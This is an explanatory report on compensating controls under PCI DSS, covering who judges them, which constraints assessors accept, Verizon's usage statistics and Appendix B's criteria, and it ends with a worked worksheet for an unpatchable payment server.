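# Compensating controls in PCI DSS and other security standards, and their use for unready AI safeguards

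## What is a compensating control, and who decides that it counts?

A compensating control is a substitute security measure. An organization uses one when it cannot meet a requirement of a security standard, for a reason it can document, and must provide the same protection another way. The most developed rules for these controls are in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle payment card data. Some companies that build AI models promise safeguards in a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards their models need at each level of capability. They face a similar problem when a promised safeguard is not ready in time.

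Suppose a shop's payment server has a known flaw that an attacker could exploit over the network. The shop would normally install the vendor's security update, but the vendor has not released one yet, and the shop cannot switch the server off without closing its tills. So it moves the server to an isolated part of its internal network, lets only the few devices that need the server connect to it, and monitors all traffic to it for signs of an attack. The flaw remains, but it is harder for an attacker to reach, and the shop is more likely to notice one who does. Apart from the tills, this example comes from the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the current text of PCI DSS. The Council presents the isolation, access limits and monitoring as parts of one compensating control, and the shop in its example needs all three.

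A requirement is a security measure that a standard obliges an organization to have. PCI DSS has 12 principal requirements, on matters from network security to staff policies, and each breaks down into many detailed ones. Each requirement has a control objective, which is the security result it is meant to achieve. For the shop, the requirement is to install security updates, and the objective is, roughly, to keep attackers from using known flaws. Compensating controls are possible because an organization can meet the objective without meeting the requirement as written, and the shop may have done so.

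Whether a compensating control has met a requirement's objective is partly a matter of judgement, because objectives tend to be vaguer than requirements. Under Requirement 1.1.2, for instance, an organization must document and assign responsibilities for its network security and make sure the people concerned understand them. The Council's stated objective is that somebody holds those responsibilities day to day and that personnel are accountable for the "successful, continuous operation" of the measures. An assessor can read a document and interview the people it names, but accountability is harder to observe.

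A constraint is an obstacle that keeps the organization from meeting the requirement. It can be technical or commercial, but it has to be legitimate, and the organization has to document it. The compensating control has to satisfy six criteria, including that it protects about as well as the original measure would have.

If it does, the shop passes. Many merchants assess themselves on a form such as the Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024), where they choose one of five answers for each requirement. "In Place" means the merchant has met the requirement as stated. "In Place with CCW" means it has met the requirement with a compensating control. The merchant must then fill in a Compensating Controls Worksheet (CCW), setting out the constraint, the substitute, the objective, any added risk, how it tested the substitute and how it will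 keep it working. The other answers are "Not Applicable", "Not Tested" and "Not in Place".

A merchant that has assessed everything and has no "Not in Place" answers gets the overall rating "Compliant", even if it used compensating controls to meet some requirements. A shop that had only scheduled its server update for next month would have to answer "Not in Place" and would normally be rated "Non-Compliant".

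### Who does what

Different organizations write the rules, enforce them and check whether a business has followed them.

- The card brands, such as Visa and Mastercard, regulate where and how businesses may use cards that carry their logos. They also run compliance programs, which determine who has to follow PCI DSS and who has to prove it.
- The PCI Security Standards Council writes PCI DSS and the official reporting forms, and it qualifies outside assessors. Five card brands founded it in 2006, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* (2026). It does not decide whether a particular business has to comply. It leaves that to the brands and the acquirers.
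- An acquirer is the bank that processes a merchant's card payments. The brands' rules on merchant compliance bind the acquirer, and the acquirer receives its merchants' reports.
- A merchant is any business that accepts the brands' cards as payment for goods or services. A service provider handles card data on behalf of other businesses, or can affect the security of that data; payment gateways and web hosts are typical cases. A company can be both. An internet provider that takes cards for its monthly bills is a merchant, and if it also hosts merchants' websites it is a service provider too.
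- A Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) works for an outside company that the Council has qualified, and the organization under assessment hires that company. An Internal Security Assessor (ISA) does similar work from inside the organization.

The assessor is the first to decide whether the shop's isolated server counts. PCI DSS requires whoever conducts the assessment to review each compensating control every year and judge whether it is sufficient in that particular environment. The acquirer or card brand then receives a report that describes the compensating controls. Because the assessor can look at the server and the acquirer works from the report, the assessor's judgement probably matters most in practice.

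Some merchants have no outside assessor. When a merchant self-assesses, its own staff examine the evidence and one of its executives signs the form. If a QSA took part, the QSA signs too, but if an ISA did, the form requires only a description of the ISA's role. Without a QSA, the merchant judges its own compensating control, and the acquirer is the first outsider who can question the reasoning. This is a weakness of self-assessment, and the worksheet only partly makes up for it because the merchant writes that too.

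### The three documents

The Report on Compliance is the full account of an assessment, and the assessor must write it on the Council's template. *The New Approach To Reporting*, by Cumberland and Holloway, two of the Council's directors, describes a first part on the organization, its environment, the overall result and the evidence, and a second part that goes through the requirements one at a time. For each requirement, the assessor records a finding, explains it and identifies the supporting evidence, such as documents, interviews, observations or system data. *PCI SSC Releases ROC Template for PCI DSS v4.0.1* explains that the Council reworked the template after users complained that it took too long to complete, required redundant information and produced an unwieldy file.

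The Self-Assessment Questionnaire is a lighter alternative for organizations whose acquirer or card brand allows it. It comes in several types for different kinds of business. Type D for merchants covers those that qualify for self-assessment but fit none of the narrower types, such as a shop that stores card data electronically. Service providers have their own version.

Each Report on Compliance or questionnaire comes with an Attestation of Compliance, a signed declaration of the results. This is usually the only document outsiders see. The Council accepts that an organization may want to keep its report or questionnaire confidential, because an attacker could learn from it. It does not consider the attestation sensitive, and it expects service providers to share theirs with customers.

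An attestation contains little information about compensating controls. AudienceView's *Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2026) is a typical filled-in example. AudienceView runs event-ticketing websites for its clients, and a QSA from Prescient Security assessed its Campus service. The form has a row for each of the 12 principal requirements, with a box to tick if the organization used a compensating control. A requirement met that way is marked "In Place" and the box is ticked, whereas the self-assessment questionnaire uses the label "In Place with CCW". A client who saw a tick beside Requirement 6 would know that the company had used a compensating control somewhere in its arrangements for secure systems and software, but not which detailed requirement it had failed to meet as written, what the constraint was, or what it did instead.

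The company has to say more about requirements that do not apply to it than about its compensating controls. The form has a table for justifying every "Not Applicable" and "Not Tested" answer. AudienceView uses it to account for dozens of detailed requirements, such as those on wireless networks, which do not apply because it does not connect such networks to its card systems. The form has no equivalent table for compensating controls, so a client who wants to know about them has to ask.

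The rating also applies only to the time of the assessment. The shop's isolated server, for example, could lose its isolation when somebody reconfigures the network. Verizon (2015) found in PCI DSS assessment data that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. The figure is old and covers compliance as a whole, but there is no obvious reason why compensating controls would hold up better than ordinary measures.

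### Where the duty to comply comes from

PCI DSS is a private standard, and most businesses have to follow it because their contracts require it. The card brands' network rules bind the acquirers, which process merchants' payments, and the acquirers pass the obligation on in their contracts with merchants. Service providers are held to it mainly by their customers, who must also comply and want to see an attestation. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta describes the standard as part of the card networks' rules and warns that the networks can impose large fines for noncompliance. Where a requirement conflicts with national or local law, the law prevails.

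The brands and acquirers therefore have a lot of discretion over whether a business has to demonstrate compliance, and in what form. If two shops have the same unpatched server and the same compensating control, one could be assessed by a QSA and the other by its own staff, because their acquirers ask for different reports.

### Versions of the standard

Compensating controls have long been part of PCI DSS. In version 1.2.1 (July 2009), the Council corrected a sentence at the top of a completed sample worksheet for compensating controls, so the worksheet must date back at least to version 1.2 (October 2008). Versions 2.0 (2010), 3.0 (2013), 3.1 (2015), 3.2 (2016) and 3.2.1 (2018) followed.

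Version 4.0, released in March 2022, was a much larger revision. It introduced the customized approach, a separate option for organizations that could meet a requirement as written but prefer another method. It also made compensating controls more visible in the paperwork. Cumberland and Holloway say that one of the changes meant to make results more transparent was a summary in the Report on Compliance that indicates whether the organization used any. In December 2022 the Council added "In Place with CCW" to the compliance statement that merchants sign at the end of the self-assessment form. In the same update it dropped "In Place with Remediation", an answer it had introduced that spring for lapses such as failing to apply security patches within 30 days.

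Organizations could keep using version 3.2.1 until 31 March 2024. Version 4.0.1, a limited revision, came out in June 2024, and the Council retired version 4.0 at the end of that year. Some of the new requirements (51, according to Bright Defense) were only best practice until 31 March 2025 and became mandatory after that. The date matters for compensating controls because, until then, a merchant that had not implemented one of these requirements could mark it "Not Applicable". Since then, a merchant to which the requirement applies has had to meet it, find an acceptable substitute or report a gap.

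From 3 June to 20 July 2026, the Council consulted its stakeholders on version 4.0.1. Its *Request for Comments* describes this as the beginning of the standard's next iteration. Its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) more cautiously gives the purpose as helping to decide whether and how to revise the standard. Among other things, the Council asked whether AI and mobile technology call for changes to particular requirements. On 10 June, it also published guidance on compensating controls and the customized approach. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* calls these options "often misunderstood".

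Assessors still judge compensating controls against version 4.0.1, because no newer version had appeared by late November 2026. The Council's announcements that autumn covered other standards, events and guidance. The latest was *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (Malone, 2026), published on 10 November.

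## Which constraints justify one, and how often are they claimed?

An organization can use a compensating control only if it has a "legitimate and documented technical or business constraint," according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Community Questions with the Council* (2022). In practice, assessors have accepted a wide range of constraints. Each year from 2018 to 2023, between 18% and 30% of the organizations Verizon assessed used at least one compensating control.

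### What makes a constraint legitimate

A technical constraint is a limit in the systems, such as an old application that cannot enforce long passwords. A business constraint comes from how the organization works, what it can pay for, or what its partners and contracts allow. Either is easy to document, but whether it is legitimate is largely a matter of opinion. Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* (2015) acknowledges that one assessor might accept a constraint that another would reject, and that assessors had no public collection of past cases to consult.

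The wording of the test seems to have tightened since then. In 2015 Verizon described it as a "legitimate technical or documented business constraint". Read literally, that doesn't require a technical constraint to be documented or a business constraint to be legitimate. The Council's 2022 wording requires both kinds to be legitimate and documented. The change may not have mattered much, because Verizon had already written "legitimate and documented" elsewhere in its 2015 report.

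The PCI Security Standards Council has been more specific about what does not justify a compensating control. O'Connor and Bloomfield, who both worked for the Council, gave the talk *All About INFI* at its community meeting in Portland, Oregon, on 12 September 2023. They said that convenience to please customers is not a constraint and that poor planning does not justify a compensating control. A conference talk is not part of the standard, but assessors had good reason to listen because O'Connor directed the Council's quality management of assessors. The talk was mainly about a worksheet for lapses that an organization had already fixed. *Items Noted for Improvement (INFI) Worksheet Discontinued* later announced that the Council had dropped the worksheet, but the two exclusions do not depend on it.

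O'Connor and Bloomfield illustrate compensating controls with an invented clean-air rule that requires staff to cycle to work five days a week. An employee who comes on a quad bike breaks the rule. A company that runs a shuttle bus in bad weather has a compensating control, because the bus also limits pollution. The constraint is fairly soft, since people can cycle in the rain but most would rather not.

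Sutcliffe, White and Holloway, in *PCI DSS v4.0*, repeated the exclusions for an Asia-Pacific audience and added a more realistic case. PCI DSS requires an external vulnerability scan at least once every three months. In their example, a technical constraint interferes with the scans, so the organization uses other measures to address the short-term risk, then resolves the constraint and returns to the normal schedule. A constraint can therefore be brief, but the organization has to know about it and act on it at the time, so a forgotten scan doesn't qualify.

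The exclusion for pleasing customers can be hard to apply. Suppose a payment gateway keeps an old, insecure connection open because some of the merchants who use it have not upgraded. The gateway is just pleasing its customers if they merely find upgrading a nuisance, but it has a much better case for a compensating control if closing the connection would stop them from taking cards at all. Verizon reported in 2015 that companies often justified compensating controls for secure configuration by saying that their business partners, even banks and card issuers, could not support newer protocols.

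### Does a lack of money count?

Verizon said in 2015 that the cost of a measure is not a legitimate constraint on its own, but that being unable to fund it might be.

The difference between objecting to a cost and being unable to pay it is clear in extreme cases. Suppose two shops each need a new payment system that costs $50,000. One has the money but would rather spend it on a new shopfront. The other is close to insolvency, and its bank has refused it a loan.

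Most organizations fall somewhere between the two. A security manager at a large retailer may truthfully tell an assessor that there is no budget for an upgrade, even though the directors had the money and chose to spend it elsewhere. Whether the retailer is "unable" to pay then depends on whether the assessor considers the department's resources or the whole company's. The company's are probably the right measure, since the whole company has to comply, and few large companies could then claim to be unable to pay.

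Excluding poor planning further limits who can claim a lack of money as a constraint. If the retailer has known for years that it would need the upgrade, its empty budget this year is a planning failure. Only organizations that could not have foreseen the cost, or could never have saved enough to cover it, can still make the claim.

In Verizon's experience, compensating controls rarely take less time and effort than meeting the original requirement, so it is also odd for a company to claim that it has the resources only for the substitute. The claim makes most sense when the two need different resources, for example when a company cannot buy a new system this year but has staff who can check its logs by hand.

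Distinguishing a company that can't afford a control from one that failed to plan for it requires examining the whole company's finances, which is a lot to ask of a security assessor. Verizon's assessors seem to have been fairly lenient. Some of the companies they passed had used compensating controls instead of tools that detect unauthorized changes to files. Verizon remarked that companies do not typically budget for these tools, which sounds more like poor planning than inability to pay.

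### What companies have cited

The best evidence on actual constraints comes from the same 2015 report. Verizon analysed final reports from 2012 to 2014 for companies that had passed their assessments. The sample was probably about 97 companies, because percentages such as 3.1%, 4.1%, 6.2% and 20.6% match 3, 4, 6 and 20 companies out of 97. Assessors had accepted every constraint in these reports, and nobody knows how many others they rejected.

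Verizon's headline figure, a margin note that puts technical constraints at 36% of the total, is almost certainly wrong. Verizon's charts for the individual requirements put the technical share between 54% and 86% for seven of the ten where companies used compensating controls. Companies made little use of them for the other three, which cover physical access, security testing and policies. Weighting each requirement by the share of companies that used a compensating control for it gives an overall technical share of about 65%. That leaves about 35% for business constraints, so the note probably has the two labels swapped.

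The table below uses the 65/35 split to turn Verizon's breakdown of each kind into rough shares of the total.

| Constraint | Share within its kind | Rough share of all constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: limits of an operating system or application | 33% | 21% |
| Technical: infrastructure or architecture combined with an application | 21% | 14% |
| Technical: vendor restrictions on changing a system | 12% | 8% |
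| Business: internal operations | 36% | 13% |
| Business: money or other resources | 36% | 13% |
| Business: third parties and vendors | 15% | 5% |
| Business: law or contract | 6% | 2% |

These categories leave about a third of the technical constraints unexplained. Vendor restrictions typically arise when a company cannot install extra software on a system without losing the vendor's support. Few constraints are legal, and today there might be none, because O'Connor and Bloomfield treated a legal exception as separate from a compensating control.

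About one in eight constraints concerned money or other resources, which could include staff. That is a substantial share for a reason whose legitimacy is doubtful.

Some of the technical constraints also look doubtful. Verizon's examples include end-of-life software that the company could not upgrade in time and critical patches that it could not apply by the deadline. Vendors usually announce the end of support well in advance. A company that still runs the old version after two years' notice may have a real technical problem on the day of the assessment, but poor planning caused it. An assessor who took the Council's 2023 exclusions literally might reject a fair number of the constraints that Verizon's assessors accepted a decade earlier.

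### Which requirements cause the trouble

Compensating controls are concentrated in a few requirements. In the 2012–2014 reports, 76% of the detailed controls had no compensating control at any company. The next table compares those reports with Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) and *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). Except in the technical column, the figures are the percentage of organizations that used at least one compensating control for the requirement.

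| Requirement | 2012–2014 | Technical share of constraints, 2012–2014 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Firewalls and network security | 33% | 68% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 2. Secure configuration | 41% | 65% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 3. Stored card data | 48% | 54% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| 4. Data in transit | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| 5. Malicious software | 15% | 86% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 6. Secure systems and software | 30% | 74% | 12.3% | 15.9% |
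| 7. Access by need to know | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| 8. Authentication | 67% | 71–73% | 21.3% | 9.5% |
| 9. Physical access | 3% | 29% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10. Logging and monitoring | 12% | 62% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| 11. Security testing | 14% | 39% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| 12. Security policies | 3% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |

The first column is not comparable with the last two. It comes from final reports, whereas the 2017 and 2023 figures come from interim reports, which assessors draft some months before the final assessment to identify what still needs fixing. An organization that fails a requirement at that stage may put a compensating control in place before the final report, so interim reports probably undercount. The ranking within each column is safer to use than the drop from one to the next. (For Requirement 8, two of Verizon's charts disagree slightly on the technical share.)

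In the early data, companies claimed compensating controls most often for authentication, mainly because of old systems. Requirement 8 says companies must make passwords unreadable in storage and transmission, but some systems could not run the secure replacements for Telnet and FTP, two protocols that send passwords in plain text. Other companies said they needed shared accounts for operational reasons.

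Forty-two percent of companies used a compensating control for the rule that they must make card numbers unreadable wherever they store them, more than for any other item in the standard. These companies mostly said that encryption slowed their systems or did not work with other software. For malicious software, companies usually said that antivirus programs interfered with another application.

Patching accounted for all the compensating controls under Requirement 6. Companies said that they could not install patches in time, that installing them might disrupt the business, or that old systems did not support them. They have continued to use compensating controls for patching. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) reports that their use rose most for patching in 2020, reaching 13.9% of organizations. By 2023, compensating controls had become more common for Requirement 6 than for authentication.

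At the other end, Verizon found it hard to think of a good reason for failing Requirement 7. Most modern systems have access controls built in, and a policy on who may see what is easy to write. The zeros in that row are mildly reassuring, because if assessors accepted any excuse, some company would probably have offered one for Requirement 7.

O'Connor and Bloomfield showed a chart of the Council's own counts, with 123 for Requirement 8, 68 for Requirement 3, 45 for Requirement 6 and 29 for Requirement 11. They labelled it only "Examples of QSAC Questionnaire", presumably meaning a survey of the companies that employ QSAs. The numbers could be counts of assessor companies, individual examples or compensating controls, and they cannot be converted into rates without a total.

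The date is also uncertain, but the chart uses the version 3 names of the requirements, such as "Protect Stored Cardholder Data", which version 4.0 changed to "Protect Stored Account Data". The answers therefore probably concern assessments under version 3, which many organizations were still using at the time of the talk. The four requirements are in the same order as in Verizon's 2017 data, which is useful support from outside Verizon's client base, but only for the ranking.

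### How many organizations use at least one

Verizon's yearly series runs from 2015 to 2023 and gives the share of organizations with one or more compensating controls for any requirement.

| Year | Organizations with at least one |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 37.5% |
| 2016 | 30.2% |
| 2017 | 41.8% |
| 2018 | 20.6% |
| 2019 | 24.7% |
| 2020 | 30.1% |
| 2021 | 22.2% |
| 2022 | 17.6% |
| 2023 | 25.4% |

The true share among organizations that pass is probably higher. In the final reports from 2012 to 2014, at least 67% of companies had used a compensating control, since that many had used one for authentication alone. Part of the gap may reflect a real decline in use, because version 3.0 relaxed some password rules that companies had struggled with, but much of it probably comes from the switch to interim reports.

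In 2017, 52.5% of organizations were fully compliant at the interim stage, and 42.2% of those needed compensating controls to comply. Without them, the rate would have been about 30%. Verizon attributes part of that year's peak to a surge in organizations that used just one compensating control, mostly for stored data, patching or authentication.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions about changes from year to year. The percentages for 2017 fit a sample of about 122 organizations, those for 2022 about 34, and those for 2023 about 63. If those sizes are right, the rise from 17.6% in 2022 to 25.4% in 2023 was from 6 organizations in 34 to 16 in 63, which could easily be chance. Verizon considers its 2021 analysis unreliable because it had so little data.

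The regional mix of organizations in Verizon's data also changes, with Asia-Pacific supplying 9.3% of the data in 2019 and 23% in 2020. Regions differ in how often they use compensating controls. In 2017, for example, 12.1% of organizations in the Americas used one for Requirement 1, while none in Asia-Pacific did. A change in the regional mix could therefore move the global figure even if no organization changed its behaviour.

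All of these organizations were also clients of a single assessor, Verizon. Companies that hire Verizon are probably larger than the typical merchant, and the data leave out the thousands of small shops that assess themselves. Small shops have fewer systems that could cause problems, but they also have less money and nobody to challenge their reasoning, so it is hard to guess whether they use compensating controls more or less often.

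Finally, the series covers only version 3 of the standard. The requirements that became mandatory on 31 March 2025 may have created new constraints, but no comparable figures exist yet. In the last years of version 3, probably about a quarter of Verizon's clients had at least one compensating control at the interim stage. Verizon does not regard higher use as a bad sign in itself, but notes that compensating controls create extra work.

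### Constraints that last for years

An organization must recheck each constraint at least once a year and stop using the compensating control once the constraint is gone, so Verizon regards compensating controls as rarely permanent. But no rule limits how many times an organization can renew one. Verizon gives an old mainframe application without proper password controls as an example of a constraint that is unlikely to change.

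On a literal reading, the age of a constraint does not matter. The test is whether the organization can meet the requirement now, and it cannot if the mainframe is still unable to enforce the password rules.

This seems too generous. The company could not have replaced the mainframe before its first-year assessment, but by the fifth year it has had plenty of time, and it probably still has the mainframe because a replacement would be expensive or disruptive. The constraint is now financial rather than technical, and cost alone is not supposed to count. Each renewal also makes it harder to deny that the company planned poorly.

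The same problem is worse with software that its vendor no longer supports. Verizon wrote in 2015 that a compensating control for such software should only be temporary, because the constraint disappears once the company upgrades. But the company decides when to upgrade, so it controls how long the constraint lasts.

Other constraints can last for years through no fault of the organization. Acquirers and card issuers need fast and constant access to card numbers, and Verizon explained in 2018 that encrypting stored numbers caused delays that spread to other businesses. Better planning by a single bank could do little about those delays. Verizon predicted in 2015 that the problem would ease as encryption became cheaper and more accessible, and it seems to have been right. Use of compensating controls for stored data fell from 14.8% of organizations in 2017 to 1.6% in 2023, or from roughly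 18 organizations to one.

Patching shows no such decline, perhaps because vendors keep releasing patches and each one can run into a new obstacle. Verizon's figures can't confirm this because they count organizations each year and don't track individual compensating controls. A company that has renewed the same control six times is counted the same way as one that has solved five problems and run into a sixth. In 2018 Verizon warned about "set-it-and-forget-it" compensating controls and urged companies to test whether the ones they used for stored data still worked as intended.

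A constraint that has lasted for years can still be legitimate, but the organization should have to do more than show that it still exists. The assessor could reasonably ask what the organization has done about it since the last assessment. The owner of the mainframe might produce a replacement plan, or evidence that no replacement is available. If it has neither, the only apparent obstacle to compliance is its own preference.

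Sometimes the requirement itself is the problem. Under PCI DSS 2.0, companies commonly used compensating controls for the rules on password length, repeated login attempts and lockout times. Verizon found it unsurprising that the Council revised most of those rules in version 3.0.

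## What must the substitute control achieve?

An organization with a legitimate constraint may propose a substitute control, but it must meet every criterion in Appendix B of PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council lists six criteria there, but the fourth only explains the third, so there are in effect five. The substitute must meet the intent and rigor of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defense, go "above and beyond" other requirements, address the added risk of not meeting the original requirement, and work now and in the future.

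### Intent and rigor

The intent of a requirement is its control objective. Since version 4.0, most requirements have included a Customized Approach Objective. The Council wrote these objectives for the customized approach, but it also tells organizations with compensating controls to use them. If a requirement has no stated objective, the organization has to work from the note on the requirement's purpose. For Requirement 6.3.3, on security updates, the stated objective is that attackers cannot compromise a system through a known vulnerability.

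This test excludes measures that are useful only for some other purpose. Insurance against data theft, for example, might pay for the damage from an attack on an unpatched server, but it would not stop the attack.

Rigor is harder to judge because Appendix B doesn't define it. A sensible reading is that the substitute should cover as much as the requirement and work as quickly. Requirement 6.3.3 gives an organization one month from release to install updates for critical vulnerabilities. An organization that instead used filters to block known attacks, and updated them only every six months, would meet the requirement's intent but with much less rigor.

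An organization sets its own deadline for fixing less serious flaws, based on its assessment of the risk. Version 4.0 had extended the one-month limit beyond critical vulnerabilities, but version 4.0.1 reversed this, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 4.0 to 4.0.1* (2024). An organization that needs three months to install a moderately important update may therefore still meet the requirement as written, and if so, it doesn't need a compensating control.

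The main judgement is how broadly to describe the intent. Far fewer substitutes would meet the objective "attackers cannot use known flaws in this server" than "card data stays safe". On the worksheet, the organization may also name an objective for its substitute that differs from the stated one. The Council presumably allows this because a substitute rarely does exactly what the original measure would have done. The assessor then has to decide whether the two objectives are close enough.

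### A similar level of defense

Under Appendix B, a substitute must "sufficiently" offset the risk the original requirement was meant to defend against, so a substitute with the right aim can still be too weak. For example, a company might tell its staff not to connect personal laptops to the network its unpatched server uses. This would reduce the risk slightly, but it would not stop an attacker who ignores the instruction.

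A substitute is hard to compare with the original control when it works at a different stage of an attack. ControlCase's *Compensating Controls* (2015), a set of slides from an assessor firm, describes an old payment system that could not encrypt the card numbers in its database. The proposed substitute was a separate network segment for the database, two-factor authentication, monthly checks for vulnerabilities, and administrative access from only a few systems. All four make the database harder to break into, but encryption protects card numbers even after a thief has copied them. Someone who stole a backup of this database could read every number in it.

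ControlCase considered this substitute acceptable, and the PCI Security Standards Council held a similar view at the time. Its *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) gives an example of a substitute for making card data unreadable that combines network segmentation, filtering by device address and one-time passwords. The Council apparently thought that strong enough barriers around readable data could be about as good as making the data unreadable. That seems generous unless the organization also protects its backups.

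ControlCase also listed gaps that no substitute could cover, such as having no firewall, no logging or no vulnerability scanning. Appendix B contains no such list, but it is hard to think of a substitute for logging that would not itself be a kind of logging.

### "Above and beyond"

This test prevents double counting. Suppose PCI DSS requires three protections for a system and a company can provide only two. If it could count one of those two as the substitute for the third, it would pass with less protection than a company that met all three requirements. Appendix B has three rules to prevent this.

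The first rule is that a measure cannot serve as the substitute if PCI DSS already requires it for the item under review. In the Council's example, administrators log in to a system over a network, and their passwords must be encrypted in transit so that an eavesdropper cannot read them. A company that sends the passwords unencrypted cannot compensate with complex passwords or a lockout after repeated failed attempts, because PCI DSS already requires both. Neither would help anyway, since an eavesdropper can read a complex password as easily as a simple one and then log in on the first attempt, without triggering the lockout.

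Under the second rule, a measure may count if PCI DSS requires it in another area but not for the item under review. The Council gives no example, but Compass IT Compliance's *PCI DSS Compensating Controls*, a guide from an assessor firm, suggests multi-factor authentication (proving identity in two or more ways). A company could use it as part of a substitute where PCI DSS does not already require it, if it addresses the risk in question.

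The third rule allows a company to combine existing requirements with new measures, as in the Council's example of the server waiting for its vendor's update. Each of the three parts of that substitute covers a weakness in the others. Segmentation separates the vulnerable server from most of the company's network, and the access limits block devices in the same segment that don't need to connect. An attacker could still take over a device that has permission, so the company also has to monitor all traffic to the vulnerable connection.

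The phrase "the item under review" in these rules is hard to interpret. In the password example, the Council treats the item as passwords in general, not just their encryption. If the item were only the encryption rule, complex passwords would belong to a different item and could count as a compensating control. But if it were the whole server, the second rule would be almost useless, because most PCI DSS requirements for systems apply to every server that handles card data. The right reading is somewhere in between, and assessors could easily disagree about where.

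A substitute can also stop being "above and beyond" when the standard changes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v.4.0 Summary of Changes* (2022) lists a new requirement, mandatory since 31 March 2025, to use multi-factor authentication for all access to the environment that holds card data. A company with ControlCase's four-part substitute would now have trouble counting the two-factor login as "above and beyond", since the standard requires one anyway. O'Reilly's *The Art of Compensating Control*, a chapter in a book on PCI compliance, warns that changes to the standard can invalidate a previously acceptable control.

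### The added risk

A compensating control must "address the additional risk" of not meeting the requirement. Extra security in an unrelated area does not qualify. For example, better locks on the server room do not reduce the risk of an attack over the network.

This test overlaps heavily with the one on level of defense, but it also covers risks that were small or absent when the organization first accepted the gap. A server that no longer gets updates becomes easier to attack as people discover more of its flaws and publish ways to exploit them. A substitute that was strong enough in the first month may therefore be too weak a year later.

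Before version 4.0, PCI DSS required the control to be "commensurate with the additional risk". Read literally, the new wording is weaker, since a measure can address a risk without matching its size. *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI* (2021), a guide from SecureTrust, another assessor firm, took "commensurate" to mean that the substitute must be as effective as the original measure. If that was right, the Council might seem to have weakened the requirement when it removed the word.

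The new wording probably did not allow weaker substitutes. The Council classed the change as a clarification, and the size of the risk still matters elsewhere in Appendix B. The substitute must still provide a similar level of defense and sufficiently offset the original risk, and the assessor must still confirm that it does so adequately. An organization that used the new wording to argue for a weaker substitute would fail those tests. Compass IT Compliance's guide to version 4.0.1 lists "commensurate" as a separate criterion, which misdescribes the text but should make little difference to the result.

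The word "commensurate" in the old wording suggests proportion, so a company could have argued that a small added risk needed only a small substitute control. It could still make a similar argument today, because a small measure can be enough to offset a small risk.

### Now and in the future

A compensating control cannot make up for a task the organization failed to do in the past. The Council's example is a task that was due two quarters ago but was not performed. Version 4.0 added this criterion, again as a clarification, and at least one assessor firm, SecureTrust, already applied it. SecureTrust described a company that stops installing updates during the holiday season and relies on extra logging, tighter access, alerts about changed files and intrusion protection. Those measures had to be running when the updates stopped, and the company needed evidence from that time.

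Short delays are less clear. Suppose a vendor ends support for a server on 1 March, the company isolates the server on 1 April, and the assessor arrives in September. SecureTrust's assessor would probably treat March as noncompliant. The company could reply that it would have had a month to install a critical update anyway, and that its control works now. Appendix B does not settle this, although the company would have a much weaker case if it had waited until August.

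The future part of the test requires the organization to keep the control effective after the assessment. It can reasonably require the organization to have a way to notice when its substitute is no longer good enough. It cannot require a guarantee against every new kind of attack, since installing updates would not provide that either.

### A worksheet for a server that cannot be patched

Each requirement needs its own Compensating Controls Worksheet, even if one control covers several requirements, as SecureTrust and Compass IT Compliance both point out.

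Up to version 3.2.1, the standard included a completed example that was not very convincing. In the Council's 2018 text, an invented company could not give each administrator a separate version of "root", the account with full control of its Unix servers. As a substitute, the company had administrators log in under their own names and use sudo, a command that lets users run approved commands with root's powers and records who ran them. But the requirement was that every user have a unique ID, and this arrangement seems to meet it directly. The Council removed the example in version 4.0 and promised a new one in separate guidance. Guidance it published in June 2026 includes a variety of completed examples.

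The most useful instructions for a server that can no longer get updates are in an older FAQ answer from the PCI Security Standards Council, *Are operating systems that are no longer supported by the vendor non-compliant* (June 2013). It allows compensating controls for such systems under strict conditions. The controls must protect the system from attacks on its unsupported code. They could include log and traffic monitoring, isolation, and allowlisting (letting only approved programs run), but the Council warns that these alone are not enough. It suggests that the organization might also have to keep identifying all known attacks on the system and updating its defenses against them. The controls should be temporary, and the organization should have an active plan to move to a supported system.

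This is stricter than the current example in Appendix B, where isolation, restricted access and monitoring can be enough. The difference makes sense if the Appendix B case is temporary, because the vendor will probably still release an update, whereas an abandoned operating system will only accumulate flaws.

The table below applies these rules to an invented retailer. Its payment server runs an operating system that stopped receiving security updates in March 2026, so the retailer cannot meet Requirement 6.3.3.

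| Field | Weak entry | Sound entry | What the weak entry fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Constraints | "The server is old and a new one would be expensive." | "Our payment software runs only on this operating system. The vendor ended support at three months' notice. We ordered a replacement that month, and it arrives in June 2027. Letters from both suppliers are attached." | The precondition of a legitimate, documented constraint |
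| 2. Definition of compensating controls | "The server has a firewall, anti-malware software and strong passwords." | "The server is on its own network segment with no internet access. Only two payment gateways and one administration computer can connect to it. It runs only approved programs. An intrusion-prevention system inspects all traffic to it and blocks known attacks. Each week an engineer reviews newly published attacks and updates the defenses. If we cannot block one, we disconnect the server and use backup terminals." | "Above and beyond", because PCI DSS already requires all three measures for this server |
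| 3. Objective | "To keep the server secure and pass the assessment." | "Original: attackers cannot compromise the server through a known flaw. Substitute: the flaws remain, but attackers cannot reach them, or we block the attack before it takes effect." | Intent and rigor, because the entry does not identify what the requirement is meant to achieve |
| 4. Identified risk | "None. The server is isolated." | "The number of unfixed flaws will grow. An attacker who takes over a gateway or the administration computer could use them to reach card numbers." | The added risk, because the retailer has not identified what its control must address |
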